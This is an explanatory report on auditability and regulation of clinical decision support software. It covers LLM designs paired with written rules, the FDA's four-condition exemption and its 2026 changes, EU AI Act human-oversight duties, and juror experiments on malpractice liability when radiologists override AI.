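The panel's review could not reveal problems that the program had failed to flag. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits, and Agweyu and colleagues report that it found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the tool. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda Health, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for the tool.

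### Joining language models to written rules

AI Consult's developers have already written rules, including severity thresholds and criteria for each colour, into its prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every case. They have published the prompt, so an auditor can compare the criteria for a red alert with the alerts that clinicians got. But the model interprets these criteria by generating text, and no separate program guarantees that it applies them. The prompt therefore shows which criteria the developers intended the model to apply but, unlike MYCIN's trace, doesn't record which rules were applied in a given case.

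Another design makes the model write down the conditions its advice depends on. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer. In one case, a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen had cancer that had possibly returned after surgery. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, provided that tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the patient's lungs could tolerate treatment. Otherwise, it recommended a gentler palliative option.

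When the test results arrive, a physician can check whether the conditions hold and see which plan follows from them. She can also object that a condition is missing, but she cannot see how the model chose these conditions or why it ranked one treatment above another.

Wang and colleagues had 250 physicians write 2,250 treatment strategies and scored each out of 100 by how fully it met requirements set by specialists. Physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with the system, which drew on the same material. The system's own strategies scored about 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it, so the physicians left out much of what it could have contributed. The scores do not measure whether physicians noticed when one of the system's conditions was wrong. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which was involved in the project.

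A stricter design has the language model translate the problem into program code, which an ordinary computer program then runs. Young describes one such method, Faithful CoT, by Lyu and colleagues. For a drug alert, the model could extract a patient's age, weight and creatinine level from his notes, and a written rule could calculate his kidney function. For the 80-year-old in the earlier example, a weight of 60 kg gives a creatinine clearance of 29.4, just below the threshold of 30 for hydrochlorothiazide. If the notes also contain a newer weight of 64 kg, the correct result is 31.4 and there should be no alert. A doctor who sees "60 kg" on the screen can correct it and know exactly how the result will change.

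Every step after the extraction is then traceable, and the doctor can check the extracted values against the notes. The extraction remains opaque, so she may not notice a relevant fact that the model left out. None of the studies of these three designs tested whether physicians catch more errors with them than with ordinary prose. According to Young, translation into code does not work for open-ended reasoning. It could handle the kidney calculation, but it could settle the anticoagulant question only if someone had first written down how heavily to weigh a stroke against a serious bleed.

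## The law on advice that a clinician can review

In the United States, a company can sell some decision support software without medical device review if doctors can check the program's advice for themselves. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A program that counts as a device may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale.

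### Four conditions

A program is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
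4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The first condition rules out every program that reads ECGs or mammograms. An ECG program that printed each criterion it applied would still be a device. The third condition rules out programs that advise patients directly.

### Applying the test to three programs

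| Condition | Drug-interaction rule | Proprietary sepsis score | Language model citing guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Depends on its inputs | Met if it reads only written records |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Depends on its inputs | Probably met |
| 3. Recommendations | Met | Not met | Met if it lists options |
| 4. Reviewable basis | Met if it shows its source | Not met | Unclear |
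| Result | Exempt | Device | Depends on its design |

The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts as an example of exempt software. A warning about taking warfarin with ibuprofen uses the patient's medication list, and the doctor can check it against a drug reference. The FDA wants the maker to keep the source up to date, display it prominently and let the user open the current version, for example through a link to the drug's official label.

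The FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a decision that staff have to make quickly. Both reasons apply even when staff can see how the alarm works, so the University of Pennsylvania's older alert, which counted abnormal signs that a nurse could check line by line, would also be a device.

A program can also count as a device because its maker discloses too little about it. In one of the FDA's examples, a program learns from 100,000 cases and uses the radiologist's written report to suggest follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The doctor has time to review the suggestions, but the program is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the data, and the key variables behind each recommendation. The FDA does not ask makers to publish their formulas, but a proprietary program has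 to come with the same plain-language background as any other.

None of the FDA's examples includes a language model. Suppose the model that advised against an anticoagulant for the 78-year-old woman uses only her written record. If it gives her doctor a list of options, it should meet the third condition. If it outputs only "do not prescribe", that is a specific directive. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but here a doctor could reasonably prescribe the drug or not.

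The fourth condition is harder to apply, because the "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence that supports it or whatever led the program to it. A cited guideline shows the doctor the supporting evidence, but it does not reliably show what led the model to its recommendation, since the model may have followed the old letter in the patient's record without mentioning it. The FDA's examples support both readings. The agency accepts a kidney-failure program that shows how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria, but it faults the mammogram program for not showing which variables influenced the result.

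When a program follows written rules, the criteria it shows on the screen are the ones it applied. A developer would therefore have a stronger case for an exemption if a language model only extracted facts from the record and written rules matched those facts to the guideline.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

The agency had taken a stricter view in the previous version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022).

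| | 2022 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single recommendation | Device | Device, but no enforcement if only one option is appropriate and the program meets the other conditions |
| Risk score | Device | No enforcement for some non-urgent scores |
| Urgent decisions | Fail conditions 3 and 4 | Fail condition 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under condition 3, as more likely with single answers and urgent decisions | Discussed under condition 4, as more likely with urgent decisions |
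| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |
| Presentation | Plain language | Plain language, with the most relevant facts first and no information overload |

Both versions recommend that the maker disclose:

- the program's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
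- the data behind the program and the results of its validation
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

These are recommendations, and a maker may satisfy the Act in another way.

The FDA's examples of risk scores show how much now depends on urgency. One program predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. In 2022 the FDA regarded any such risk score as a specific output, which made the program a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against this program unless the prediction is for the next 24 hours. A doctor can read the four-input formula equally well in both cases, but has less time to do so in the second. The FDA could also reverse its enforcement policy without a change in the law, so a company that relies on this policy is less secure than one with an exempt program.

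Lawyers disagreed about how much the revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the changes incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) described them as more than minor and called it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger quote FDA commissioner Makary as saying the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

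### The dispute over urgency and automation bias

The FDA argues that a doctor who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a program's advice and is more likely to over-rely on it. The agency should therefore check programs that doctors cannot check themselves.

Critics objected that Congress had not written this into the Act. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, attacked the 2022 guidance for adding time-critical decisions to the definition of a device. He thought such additions hampered developers and the physicians who use their products. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), other critics saw the FDA's conditions as an obstacle to innovation.

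Thompson's objection was strongest against the third condition, which covers recommendations without limiting how quickly the doctor has to act on them. It is weaker against the fourth, because independent review takes time and a program for decisions that leave no time can hardly enable it. The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth condition, though some of its examples still cite both. This change exempts very little urgent software, because a program that fails any one condition is a device.

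The evidence was also in dispute. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked the FDA to describe the research it had reviewed on automation bias and any reports of harm to patients. The 2026 guidance cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 aerospace conference paper. There is better medical evidence that doctors follow wrong advice, including the experiments with mammograms and ECGs. The effect of urgency is less certain. In the tumour-cell experiment, a time limit made the pathologists' errors larger but not more frequent.

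The FDA also dropped its 2022 claim that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose uncritically from a list. It gives no reason in the new guidance. A ranked list might not help much if doctors usually take the first item.

### Does access lead to review?

The exemption depends on whether the maker intends doctors to be able to review the basis for the advice. The maker does not have to show that doctors do review it or that doing so helps them catch errors. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

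Much of the recommended disclosure may also appear somewhere other than the doctor's screen. The maker can put the program's purpose, inputs, method and validation results in the labelling, which includes documents that come with the product. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy the program could use these documents to judge whether the validation patients resembled the hospital's, but a doctor with two minutes for a patient is unlikely to open them.

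People often leave a reference unread even when it is one click away, as in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. Nearly half of the students who did open the handbook in that experiment still missed the error. Showing the reasoning itself may not help either, as in the apartment-price experiments.

The fourth condition also applies only to recommendations that the software presents. When the thyroid alert at Partners HealthCare stopped appearing for new patients, their doctors had no recommendation to review. Doctors could learn from the validation results how often a program misses something, but not whether a rule has broken since installation.

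None of this shows that the FDA should review every drug alert. Hospitals have thousands of them, many simple enough for a pharmacist to check, and a long review could delay useful corrections. But the fact that a doctor could have checked the advice is a weak reason to exempt a program from review. Its maker could make a stronger case by planting errors in the program's advice and measuring how many of them typical users catch in the time they normally have.

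### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight an obligation for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

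In the American system, a maker whose program fails the fourth condition can still seek permission to sell it as a device, so an opaque sepsis model could reach hospitals this way. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must let people interpret and override its output, even though regulators also examine the system. But interpreting an output is less demanding than reviewing its basis. A nurse might correctly interpret a sepsis score if she knows how many patients with that score had sepsis at her hospital, even if she cannot see what raised it.

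The article mentions the available interpretation tools. These could include after-the-fact explanations such as heat maps, which did little to protect clinicians from Jabbour's biased model. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself either, since Lyell's students had been warned that alerts could be wrong.

Most medical AI will fall under these rules. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk if both conditions are met: it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. That covers most diagnostic imaging and decision support software but excludes some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves.

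Article 14 does not yet apply to these devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

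Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and facilities for assessing products. Medical device companies had asked to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, to avoid complying with two sets of rules, but legislators refused. However, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where device law already imposes equivalent ones. It has also proposed a revision of device law under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, so by 2028 Article 14 could matter less for them than it does under the current text.

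### What an override may cost the doctor

A doctor who is free to override a program may still have to defend her decision in court. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues asked 282 mock jurors about an invented malpractice case. In the case, a 50-year-old patient came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

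The researchers varied only how the radiologist had read the scan:

| Radiologist's procedure | Jurors | Found a breach of duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Read it without the AI, then again with it | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the procedure.

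AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passively deferring to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, because the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding. Jurors may instead have thought that two readings showed more care than one. To separate the effect of reading twice from that of reading first without the AI, the researchers would need a third group of jurors, whose radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times.

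Even with two readings, more than half of the jurors found a breach. A radiologist who expects such a finding may follow a flag she doubts, as two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study felt they would have to. But the experiment did not include a radiologist who harmed a patient by following wrong advice, so it cannot show that following the program is legally safer. The jurors also judged a short written case, without the opposing experts they would hear at a trial.

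An earlier experiment suggested that jurors blame the radiologist less when they know the AI's error rates. The validation results that the FDA asks makers to disclose could therefore help a doctor defend an override. If only one in eight of a program's alerts is correct, a doctor who dismisses an alert after examining the patient may have acted reasonably even if the patient turns out to be ill.

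Reading every scan twice would take longer, and the first reading is useful as evidence only if the hospital keeps a record of it. It is also unknown whether reading twice reduces liability when the AI misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026). In the Nottingham mammography experiment, the program harmed readers' accuracy most on the cancers it had missed.
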